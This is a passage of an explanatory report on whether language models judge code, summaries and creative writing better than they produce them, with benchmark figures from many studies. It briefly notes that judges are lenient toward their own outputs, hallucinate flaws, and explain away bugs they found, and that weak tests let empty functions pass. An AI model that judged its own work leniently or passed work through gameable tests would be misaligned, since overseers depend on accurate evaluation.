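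Surprisingly, models' judging accuracy was nearly unrelated to how often they could solve the problem, and they judged their own counterfeits about as well as those of other models. GPT-4, by contrast, was especially lenient towards its own Blocksworld plans. This difference may arise because GPT-4's plans were compared with wrong plans that were mostly easy to judge, while every counterfeit came from a model and had passed a filter.

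GPT-4 still accepts some programs with small flaws. In one LeetCode problem, a number qualifies if the digits of its square can be split into parts that add up to the number. For example, 36 qualifies because 36² = 1296 and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. The task is to add up the squares of all qualifying numbers up to n. GPT-4 accepted a counterfeit that stops as soon as the parts add up to the number, even if digits remain. This program gives the right answer for every n up to 36 but fails at 37, because 37² = 1369 and 1 + 36 = 37, which leaves the 9 unused. In another case, GPT-4 noticed that a program ignored capital letters, assumed that this didn't matter, and accepted it.

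### Solving a problem and judging other solutions

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a test called CodeJudge-Eval to compare how well models write and judge solutions to the same problems. It contains 1,860 solutions, written by 16 models, to 457 problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems from public websites. In the easiest version, the judge has to classify each solution as correct, failing to compile, or having some other error.

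A judge that always answers that a solution has some other error is right 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer the macro F1 score. For each category, F1 combines the share of the judge's picks that are right with the share of that category's solutions that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages F1 over the three categories, so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rare ones. Random guessing scores 25.7, always giving the most common answer 29.9, GPT-4o 38.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.8, the best result. All eight open models in the main comparison, none larger than 12 billion parameters, scored below random guessing.

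The researchers then took the problems that each model had solved and tested how well it judged other models' solutions to them. The models were notably worse at judging these solutions than at solving the problems, so writing a correct program didn't ensure accurate judging. Some of the gap may come from memory, because a model that has seen a solution in training can reproduce it without being able to analyse a different one. Easier problems weren't easier to judge.

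A judge that can solve a programming problem can't just compare its own answer with the candidate, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. It still has to work out whether they do the same thing on every input. *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey by He, Shi and colleagues (2025), cites a finding that giving the judge a correct program doesn't generally improve its verdicts on code, perhaps for this reason. By contrast, in the mathematics experiments described earlier, a reference answer made grading almost perfect.

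Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions written by the same models or by people. They compared the verdicts with test results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge.

| Language | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Kappa, GPT-4 Turbo | Kappa, the other seven |
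|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.09 |

The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of correct Java methods and 79% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct methods from wrong ones. The functions in this benchmark often depend on other code the judge wasn't given, but the results were similar for functions without such dependencies.

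Crupi and colleagues also read a sample of the mistakes. When judges accepted a wrong program, the most common reason was a missed bug (37%), followed by missing context (32%) and ambiguous requirements (27%). When they rejected a correct program, the most common reason was hallucination (33%). The judges flagged statements that weren't in the code or reported features as missing when they were there, much as GPT-4 had hallucinated lines in graphs.

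Planted bugs were much easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted, and used a program to insert a bug into a copy of each. Each model rejected at least 88% of the altered copies. Tests built from planted bugs may overstate how well a model finds the mistakes models make. The researchers also rewrote each correct function without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming a variable. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, so its earlier approval had depended partly on how the code looked.

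All the judges seemed to undervalue code written by people. The human-written Java methods all passed the tests, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 53% of them, compared with 72% of correct methods overall. People had solved every problem in the set, including those the models failed to solve, so the human solutions probably cover more of the difficult problems. The lower acceptance rate may therefore reflect difficulty rather than a bias against human code.

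### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests selection instead. It contains 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong candidate, based on competition problems published between 2023 and 2025. In code generation, the judge chooses between two solutions. In code repair, it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two fixes. In test generation, it chooses between two test cases, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing scores 50%.

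The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 26 judges in percent.

| Judge | Long reasoning | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
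| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B, trained as a judge | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

Test cases were the hardest to judge on average. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest this is because models see fewer of them in training and the prompt gives less information. The judge also has to solve the problem for a given input to know whether the expected output is right, so judging has no obvious advantage over generating.

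Models that were good at writing code weren't reliably good at judging it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised in code, scored only a few points above the weakest judges. Training a model specifically to judge didn't reliably help either.

The researchers also had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-scoring program as the judge's choice. About half of these comparisons ended in a tie. The table shows four judges' results on code generation, with an added column for what those results would be if a coin toss settled each tie.

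| Judge | Right | Tied | Right after coin tosses | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 67.1% |

Ties explain most of the difference for the first three, but direct choice still wins. The same comparison works for yes/no verdicts. If a judge accepts right programs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, chooses the program it accepts, and tosses a coin otherwise, it picks the right one with probability

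(1 + a − b)/2.

This is also its accuracy on a yes/no test with equal numbers of right and wrong programs. A score of 60% on counterfeits therefore corresponds to 60% on pairs. If the model is more accurate when it chooses directly between two programs, the gain must come from seeing them together, which can draw attention to the lines where they differ.

When judges chose directly between two programs, swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code, with twelve judges averaging 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each set contains only problems that its generator sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the sets probably differ in difficulty as well as in style.

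### Long reasoning and requests for explanations

All 17 reasoning models in CodeJudgeBench beat all nine other models. The worst reasoning model averaged 62.6%, and the best of the others averaged 59.1%. Reasoning models are also newer on the whole, so this isn't a clean comparison. The closest to a clean one is between two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 67.7%, and the one trained for coding averaged 57.2%.

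Results on other tasks are less uniform. In *MCTS-Judge*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared judges on three benchmarks of code correctness. BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use many Python libraries, the sample from APPS has 100 competition problems, and HumanEval-X has introductory tasks in five programming languages.

| Judge | BigCodeBench | APPS | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, reasoning | 82.0% | 75% | 85.8% |
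| o1-mini, reasoning | 75.7% | 78% | 92.4% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.0% | 60% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 63.3% | 62% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with MCTS-Judge | 71.2% | 79% | 85.2% |

QwQ-32B did worse than a smaller coding model on BigCodeBench, where the judge has to know what library functions do and can't replace that knowledge by reasoning about each step.

Asking a model to explain its verdict is different from letting it reason first. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program. The models often rejected correct programs, and they did so more often with the more detailed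 prompts.

The third prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the model can't use the explanation to reach its verdict. It also asks for a reason and a fix with any rejection, which may encourage the model to look for faults. The prompt for checking graph colourings had a similar instruction, and GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring.

### What running the code adds

A judge that can run a program doesn't have to work out what it does by reading it. In the bracket example, a quarter of all strings of four brackets expose the error, so ten random ones would miss it less than 6% of the time, even if the judge never suspected that order matters. The judge still needs to know the right answer for each string, and the CodeJudgeBench results suggest that models often get these answers wrong.

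The studies of counterfeits, CodeJudge-Eval, CoderEval (the benchmark of Crupi and colleagues) and CodeJudgeBench all used tests to establish the right verdicts. A judge that ran the same tests would therefore always agree with the answer key, and the scores of judges that only read the code show how far they fall short of that. The tests can be wrong too. Crupi and colleagues removed 26 Java problems after finding that a function that was empty or returned a fixed value passed all the tests. He and colleagues add that tests are hard to write for some programs, such as those that collect data from websites or train AI models.

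MCTS-Judge simulates tests instead of running the program. GPT-4o writes test cases from the task description. The judging model splits its assessment into smaller checks, tries several sequences of them, and works through the program line by line on some of the tests. It favours sequences whose verdict agrees with this simulated run. The method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's accuracy by 17 points on APPS and by 8 on BigCodeBench. But a judge that used GPT-4o's test cases alone scored only 55% on APPS, so the simulated tests weren't a reliable substitute for real ones. A model that mistakes a faulty program's intended behaviour for its actual behaviour may make the same mistake when it simulates the run.

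Real test results seem to help more clearly with repair. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which many models, when told which test had failed, repaired programs more often than they wrote correct ones from scratch.

Jin and Chen propose running the code to catch false rejections. When the model rejects a program, their filter runs both the original and the model's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests based on the requirements. If the original passes everything, the complaint was probably false. The model suggests where a program might fail, but the decision depends on the tests, so a bug that no test covers can still get through.

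### Newer models

The strongest recent result comes from *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 14 models 500 programs in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. They asked whether a stated property held for all inputs, such as that the program always stops or never uses memory it shouldn't. Formal verification tools had established the right answers, and the property held in half of the cases.

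One program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number x until x reaches 0. If x starts even, the program stops. If x starts odd, the program eventually computes 1 − 2. Because x can't hold negative numbers, the result wraps around to the largest possible value, which is also odd, so the program runs forever. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrapping but still concluded that x must reach 0.

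Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, confirming 98.3% of the properties that held and catching 92.0% of the violations. All 14 models confirmed more than 84% of the properties that held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. A model that confirms a property hasn't necessarily considered every input, because it would also confirm the property if it had failed to find a violation.

Violations were much harder to catch in longer programs. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of them in programs of 101 to 200 lines, and Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 90.0% in the shortest programs to 32.1%. Even these programs were single files of under 400 lines, far smaller than most software. Bayer's team used a model to classify 1,069 missed violations. In 44%, the judge had overlooked the input that triggers the problem. In 27%, it had found the problem and then explained it away, as GPT-4 did with capital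 letters.

Long reasoning alone didn't solve this. DeepSeek-R1 did not do meaningfully better than DeepSeek-V3.2 without built-in reasoning, and turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B left its detection of violations at about 48%. Bayer and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records from a tool that follows a program's possible paths for all inputs at once and reports where the program fails. Detection rose to 56.7% without reasoning and 67.3% with it, and it also improved on kinds of violation that the records didn't cover. This is direct evidence that practice can improve a judge. But the model also ran out of room to finish its answers more often, and its accuracy on properties that held fell from 90.7% to 78.0%.

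A model can judge code correctly for the wrong reasons, as GPT-4 did with plans. *Solver to System* (2026) asked models whether scientific simulation code was valid and examined why they rejected it. An expert reviewed ten of Gemini 2.5 Flash's justifications and found false claims about the code in four.

Some disputes can't be settled from the visible code alone. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) discusses a report that a fragment of C could write past the end of its memory. Whether the report is right depends on whether the missing code can supply text without the usual end marker. The paper therefore defines a correct verdict relative to a set of allowed ways to complete the program. Without an agreed set, two careful reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same code.

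## Finding unfaithful claims in summaries

A judge of code may not see the other files that determine whether the code works. A judge of a summary seems to be in a better position, because the prompt usually contains the whole source text. A summary is **faithful** if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. A summary can therefore be faithful while repeating a mistake in the source, and adding a correct birth date that the source omits makes it unfaithful. Researchers usually call unfaithful claims hallucinations.

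Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give an example from sports news. An article says Jose Aldo will defend his belt for the eighth time when he fights Conor McGregor, but a model's summary calls the fight McGregor's eighth defence. A judge can find the error by comparing the summary with one sentence of the article.

### Comparing each claim with the whole source

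Unfaithful claims should be easy to find because the judge has the source text and can check each claim separately, without tracking the effects of earlier steps as it must when checking a plan.

But each check can involve the whole text. The judge has to find the passage that supports a claim or, if the claim is invented, establish that no passage does. A five-sentence summary and a 40-sentence article give 200 pairs of sentences to compare, and some claims combine two distant passages. Wrong claims also tend to reuse the article's words, as in the McGregor example, where only the owner of the belt changed. Small error rates add up over many claims, as they do over the lines of a graph colouring.

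Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested judges on four sets of summaries. The judge either read each summary whole or checked separate claims that a model had extracted from it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, averaged over the four sets, was about 77% on whole summaries and 73.0% on separate claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini showed a similar difference. The prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but there was no sign that splitting summaries into claims helps a strong judge. It did help a small specialised detector on the hardest set.

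### Summaries with planted errors

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called SummEdits, which covers ten kinds of text, including news, podcasts, US bills and scenes from Shakespeare. For each kind, an annotator checked a few dozen summaries against their sources and threw out any with a flaw. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote many slightly altered versions of each remaining summary. The same annotator marked every version as consistent with the source, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers dropped the borderline ones.

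One summary said that a method boosts results when training data is limited. Replacing "boosts" with "improves" kept the summary faithful, but replacing "limited" with "abundant" made it unfaithful. After reading the source once, an annotator could judge dozens of such edits quickly, which reduced the cost to about $300 per kind of text. The test has 6,348 summaries, 63% of them unfaithful. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

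| Judge | All ten kinds | US bills | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (estimate) | 90.9 | 87.5 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4, also shown the original summary | 88.9 | 85.5 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.3 | 63.6 | 68.1 |
| QAFactEval, a specialised detector | 65.7 | 54.4 | 61.9 |

GPT-4 was the only model within ten points of the human estimate. However, the annotators had an advantage because each had read and approved the original summary before judging the edits. When GPT-4 also got the original summary, it came within two points of them. Most of the human lead therefore seems to come from knowing what had changed. Laban and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty lies in matching the summary's facts to the document without that knowledge.

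GPT-4's score also depended on the kind of error. It scored 92.7% on summaries with an added negation, but only 81–82% where the edit changed a name or phrase or swapped a word for its opposite. It scored 81.0% on summaries with one kind of error and 94.3% on those with four kinds. Summaries written by a good model probably have few errors each, so they are more like the harder cases in this test.

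Laban and colleagues also examined the explanations that models gave for rejecting unfaithful sentences from an older test. Of 16 models, only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard gave fully correct explanations more than half the time. As with plans, a model could reach the right verdict without finding the error. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave more accurate verdicts than Claude 1.3 but only about half as many correct explanations.

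### Summaries that divide the detectors

FaithBench, a 2024 test, uses errors that models made on their own. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, each summarized the same 75 articles, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Even the best detectors scored near 50%.

That figure is weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because FaithBench selected the articles on which five detectors disagreed most often. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so if they disagreed on every summary in a test, their average accuracy would be 50%, however good they were elsewhere. The effect is weaker in FaithBench because it selected articles rather than individual summaries, but it still pulls average accuracy toward 50%.

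Tamber and colleagues ran the same judges on FaithBench and on three datasets that were not selected this way. The first four rows of the table all use the same prompt, and the figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Set of summaries | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, by models from before ChatGPT | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| RAGTruth, by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| TofuEval, of meetings | 81.6 | 75.6 |
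| FaithBench | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| FaithBench, with annotated examples | 79.5 | 84.0 |

The last row is FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues. When the judge assesses one of the ten summaries of an article, its prompt also contains the other nine, each with the annotators' labels, the passages they marked as unsupported and the matching parts of the source. Without these annotated examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8% on FaithBench with any prompt.

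The examples could help by showing the judge how strict the annotators were. They may also reveal the error the judge is looking for, since models that summarise the same article often make mistakes about the same sentence. As Tamber and colleagues added examples, the judge caught more unfaithful summaries, while the number of faithful summaries it wrongly flagged rose only slightly. The method suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but it can't help with a new article until people have annotated several summaries of it.

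### How often current models write unfaithful summaries

Vectara, a company that sells a detector of unfaithful text, runs a leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model has to summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. Vectara's detector then classifies the summary as faithful or unfaithful. When the current version appeared, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of unfaithful summaries, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. CodingFleet (2026), which reproduces the leaderboard from May 2026, lists rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

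Such rates depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models assess the same 511 Gemini 2.0 Flash responses, including summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of them (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%). Gemini flagged 29 of o3-mini's responses, so it did not judge its own more leniently.

Human labels avoid this problem but cover fewer summaries. Ding and colleagues had two annotators label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They found 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences unfaithful, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small model. At an average of about five sentences per summary, about 27% of GPT-5's summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence if its errors were independent. But the articles came from FaithBench, so the rate for ordinary articles is probably lower.

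### When most summaries are faithful

A detector that looks accurate on a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose that 3% of summaries are unfaithful, and that a detector correctly classifies 84% of the unfaithful summaries and 84% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, we would expect it to flag about 25 of the 30 unfaithful ones and 155 of the 970 faithful ones, so about 86% of its flags would be false alarms.

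| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Faithful | 155 | 815 | 970 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 flags, 25 (14%) are correct. A person who checks every flag would read about seven summaries for each error found. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false rejection rate from 16% to about 2.6% while still catching 84% of the errors.

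The detector is still useful as a filter. Of the 820 summaries it accepts, 5 are unfaithful, which is 0.6% compared with 3% before filtering. However, it also rejects 155 faithful summaries.

The detector in this example would also distort a leaderboard, since it would flag 18% of the summaries as unfaithful, six times the true rate. Vectara's detector can't raise false alarms this often on every model's summaries, because it flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. But it may raise more of them on summaries that paraphrase more freely, so some of the difference between models could come from style.

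### Disputed claims and omissions

Some claims are not clearly faithful or unfaithful. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, an article says that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to put on a green jacket, and that he had six of them by 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, but a reader who doesn't know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket may call the claim invented, while someone who follows golf will probably call it supported.

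Ding and colleagues gave such claims their own category, "out-dependent". A sentence is faithful if the source alone implies it, and out-dependent if it follows only when reliable outside knowledge is added to the source. Any other sentence is contradicting if it conflicts with the source and fabricated if it doesn't. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent and 15% were unfaithful. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous, meaning that different readings of the wording led to different labels. For GPT-5, the two disputed categories, out-dependent and ambiguous, made up 16% of sentences, while unfaithful sentences made up 6%. A detector that treats all outside knowledge as an error would therefore give GPT-5 a much higher rate of unfaithful sentences than one that allows it.

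The 84.0% for o3-mini excludes disputed cases. FaithBench's annotators could mark an unsupported passage as unwanted, benign (missing from the article but backed by general knowledge or common sense) or questionable. Tamber and colleagues scored only the summaries labelled unwanted or consistent, which left out 151 of the 750. Here is how often o3-mini flagged each kind when given the annotated examples.

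| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

The judge's performance was close to chance on the questionable and benign summaries, but the annotators also agreed less on those summaries. More than half of the summaries in FaithBench were unwanted, so most of o3-mini's flags were right, unlike in the example with 3%.

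Some of a judge's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Laban and colleagues inspected 101 summaries from AggreFact that GPT-4 had rejected and the original annotators had accepted. In 80 cases, GPT-4's explanation identified a real inconsistency, at least in part. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off or at a minimum, on QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries. The models agreed with the original labels 86.0% and 87.7% of the time. After two people reconsidered the 41 disputed cases, agreement rose to 90.2% and 96.2%.

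The size of this rise is uncertain. The two people were among the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they couldn't agree, they settled it by a vote among five labels, two of which were the models' own verdicts. Atasoy and colleagues didn't recheck the summaries on which both models had agreed with the original label, so any mistakes shared by all three remain. On a larger set, SummEval, they rechecked 100 of the 242 disputed cases and estimated the rest. The estimate is about 91% for both models, but 81.6% of the original labels were "faithful", so a judge that accepted every summary would have scored 81.6% against them.

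None of these scores measures omissions. If an article reports that a drug worked but that two patients died, a summary that mentions only the success can mislead even though every claim in it is faithful. Checking the summary's claims won't reveal the omission, so the judge has to go through the source and decide which facts a short summary needs, and people may reasonably disagree about that. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid unfaithful claims entirely by copying the article. Saunders and colleagues found that judging stayed ahead of generation at every model size on topic-based summaries, but those summaries had to cover a given topic as well as be accurate, so we can't tell from that lead how well the models detected unfaithful claims.

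### Conditions under which detection is ahead of writing

Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a detector on their labelled sentences, leaving out the disputed ones. It caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, and 69.8% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy of 82.5% implies it wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful sentences. Applying these rates to three of the writers shows how much the benefit depends on how often the writer errs.

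| Writer | Unfaithful sentences | Share of flags that are right | Unfaithful after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 27% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 43% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 85% | 13% |

By the filtering measure, detection adds something in every row, from about two points for the most careful writer to 19 for the least. The calculation treats disputed sentences as faithful and assumes that GPT-5 judges every writer equally well. GPT-5 probably does worse on strong writers, including itself, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. GPT-5's detection rates may also overstate its ability, because it was one of five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to review their labels.

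A detector can also be of little use even if it raises few false alarms. Of the sentences DeepSeek-V3 flagged, 90.1% were unfaithful, but it caught only 21.3% of all the unfaithful sentences. If 6% of a writer's sentences were unfaithful, removing the ones it flagged would leave about 4.8% unfaithful. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, caught 64.7%. Long reasoning therefore seems to help with finding errors here, as it did with choosing between programs.

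Ding and colleagues also tested keeping only the sentences that GPT-5 judged explicitly supported by the source. With access to the web pages the annotators had saved, GPT-5 put more than 60% of the sentences in this group, and fewer than 4% of them were unfaithful, compared with about 15% of all sentences. The test pooled the output of many models, so part of this gain may come from keeping more sentences from models that make fewer errors. The group mostly contains close paraphrases, which are the easiest claims to check and probably seldom wrong.

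Deleting every flagged sentence also removes faithful ones that were flagged by mistake. In 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, the filter in the table would remove about 43 unfaithful sentences and 56 faithful ones. It is therefore safer to have the model recheck each flagged sentence against the source, or write a new summary, than to delete the sentence.

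## Judging open-ended writing

A judge can check a summary's claims against the source text, but a short story has no source or answer key. A story prompt also has many good answers, whereas each of the sudokus had only one. Most studies therefore measure agreement with readers by giving the judge two pieces of writing and counting how often it picks the one that people preferred.

### Two expectations

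Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, expect judging to be easier than writing. Readers can recognise a compelling story that they couldn't have written, which Davidson and colleagues call the aesthetic gap. A writer has to find a story that is both good and new among a huge number of possible stories, while a judge only has to evaluate a finished one.

If there are many ways to write a good story, a model trained on a lot of fiction may write an acceptable one at the first attempt. A judge has to rank several acceptable stories by a standard that nobody has spelled out, so the same model could write acceptable stories and still rank them almost at random.

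Motwani and colleagues give a formula that helps to compare the two views. When a judge chooses between two answers from the same model,

gap = μ × ν,

where μ is the average difference in quality between the two answers, and ν is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds one half, with large differences counting for more. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If they differ by only 0.04, a perfect judge gains just 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. A model can therefore have excellent taste and still gain little from using it on its own stories.

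A model's writing and its taste can also change separately. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that the training models receive after learning to predict text made the stories they wrote more predictable, but barely shifted their preferences as judges towards predictable writing.

### How far readers agree

Disagreement among readers limits how well any judge can do. Suppose that 80% of readers prefer the first of two stories. Two readers picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a judge that names the favourite matches a random reader 80% of the time. In general, if two readers agree on a share c of the pairs, no judge can match a single reader more often than

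(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

A judge can match individual readers more often than the readers match each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives an example in which experts and a model judge compared pairs of reports on research ideas. Two experts made the same choice 58% of the time, which limits how often a judge could match an individual expert to about 70%. The model judge did so 68% of the time, though with only ten pairs of reports, the uncertainty on that figure runs from 54% to 80%.

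Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured agreement on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Their readers were 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared pairs of excerpts, one by an MFA writer and one by a model, both imitating the same acclaimed author in up to 450 words. The model either worked from a prompt or had been trained on the author's complete works. In the table, κ (kappa) is the readers' agreement on writing quality. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that readers who guessed would agree half the time.

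| Readers | Model's preparation | Chose the model's text | κ | Limit for any judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | prompt only | 27% | 0.41 | 82% |
| MFA writers | author's works | 58% | 0.67 | 91% |
| General readers | prompt only | 57% | 0.08 | 64% |
| General readers | author's works | 70% | 0.12 | 67% |

(The two figures for "prompt only" in the third column follow from the published odds ratios.)

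General readers agreed little with one another, so even an ideal judge would match them less than 70% of the time. Experts and general readers also preferred different texts when the model had only a prompt, so a judge that matches one group will often disagree with the other. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons that 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave for such choices. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

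Experts agree less on some qualities than on others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published figures, including some from a test in which three experts from a group of ten judged each of 48 stories. Their agreement (κ) was 0.39 for structure and for pacing, and 0.27 for coherence. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached 0.19.

### Model judges compared with readers

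*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five sets of human preferences into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 comparisons. Experts supplied the first four sets in the table below, and ordinary users supplied the last. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and a small judge that the researchers trained on 1,000 model-written passages and experts' edits of them.

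| Set | Pairs | What the judge compares | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | human and model writing | 7.5 | 67.7 | 99.8 |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | long stories by people and models | 56.2 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
| LAMP | 1,206 | model-written paragraphs and edited versions | 37.8 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | an acclaimed author and an MFA writer's imitation | 47.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
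| LM Arena | 1,959 | answers by two models | 55.4 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Average of the sets | | | 40.9 | 64.3 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o scored 7.5%, far below what guessing would give, so it could tell human writing from model writing almost every time and preferred the model's. A program that only detects AI text scored 100% on the same set, so the human text was always the correct choice. The trained judge's 99.8% may therefore come more from recognising human writing than from judging quality.

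The LAMP results matter more for a model that revises its own drafts. o3 preferred the version rated worse 59% of the time, although this figure depends on the assumption that an expert's edit improves a passage, and a second expert didn't check each one. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025) studied edits that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o proposed. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu cite this work as showing that models often judge good and poor edits equally acceptable.

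Obvious flaws make judging easier, so the 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, contain no serious grammatical or factual mistakes. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point out of three. Fourteen model judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, and the best reached 68.7% on the English pairs. Disagreement among readers can't explain these low scores, because the selection excluded many of the pairs on which readers would disagree. Reasoning models had no advantage, although long reasoning helped models judge programs and find unfaithful sentences.

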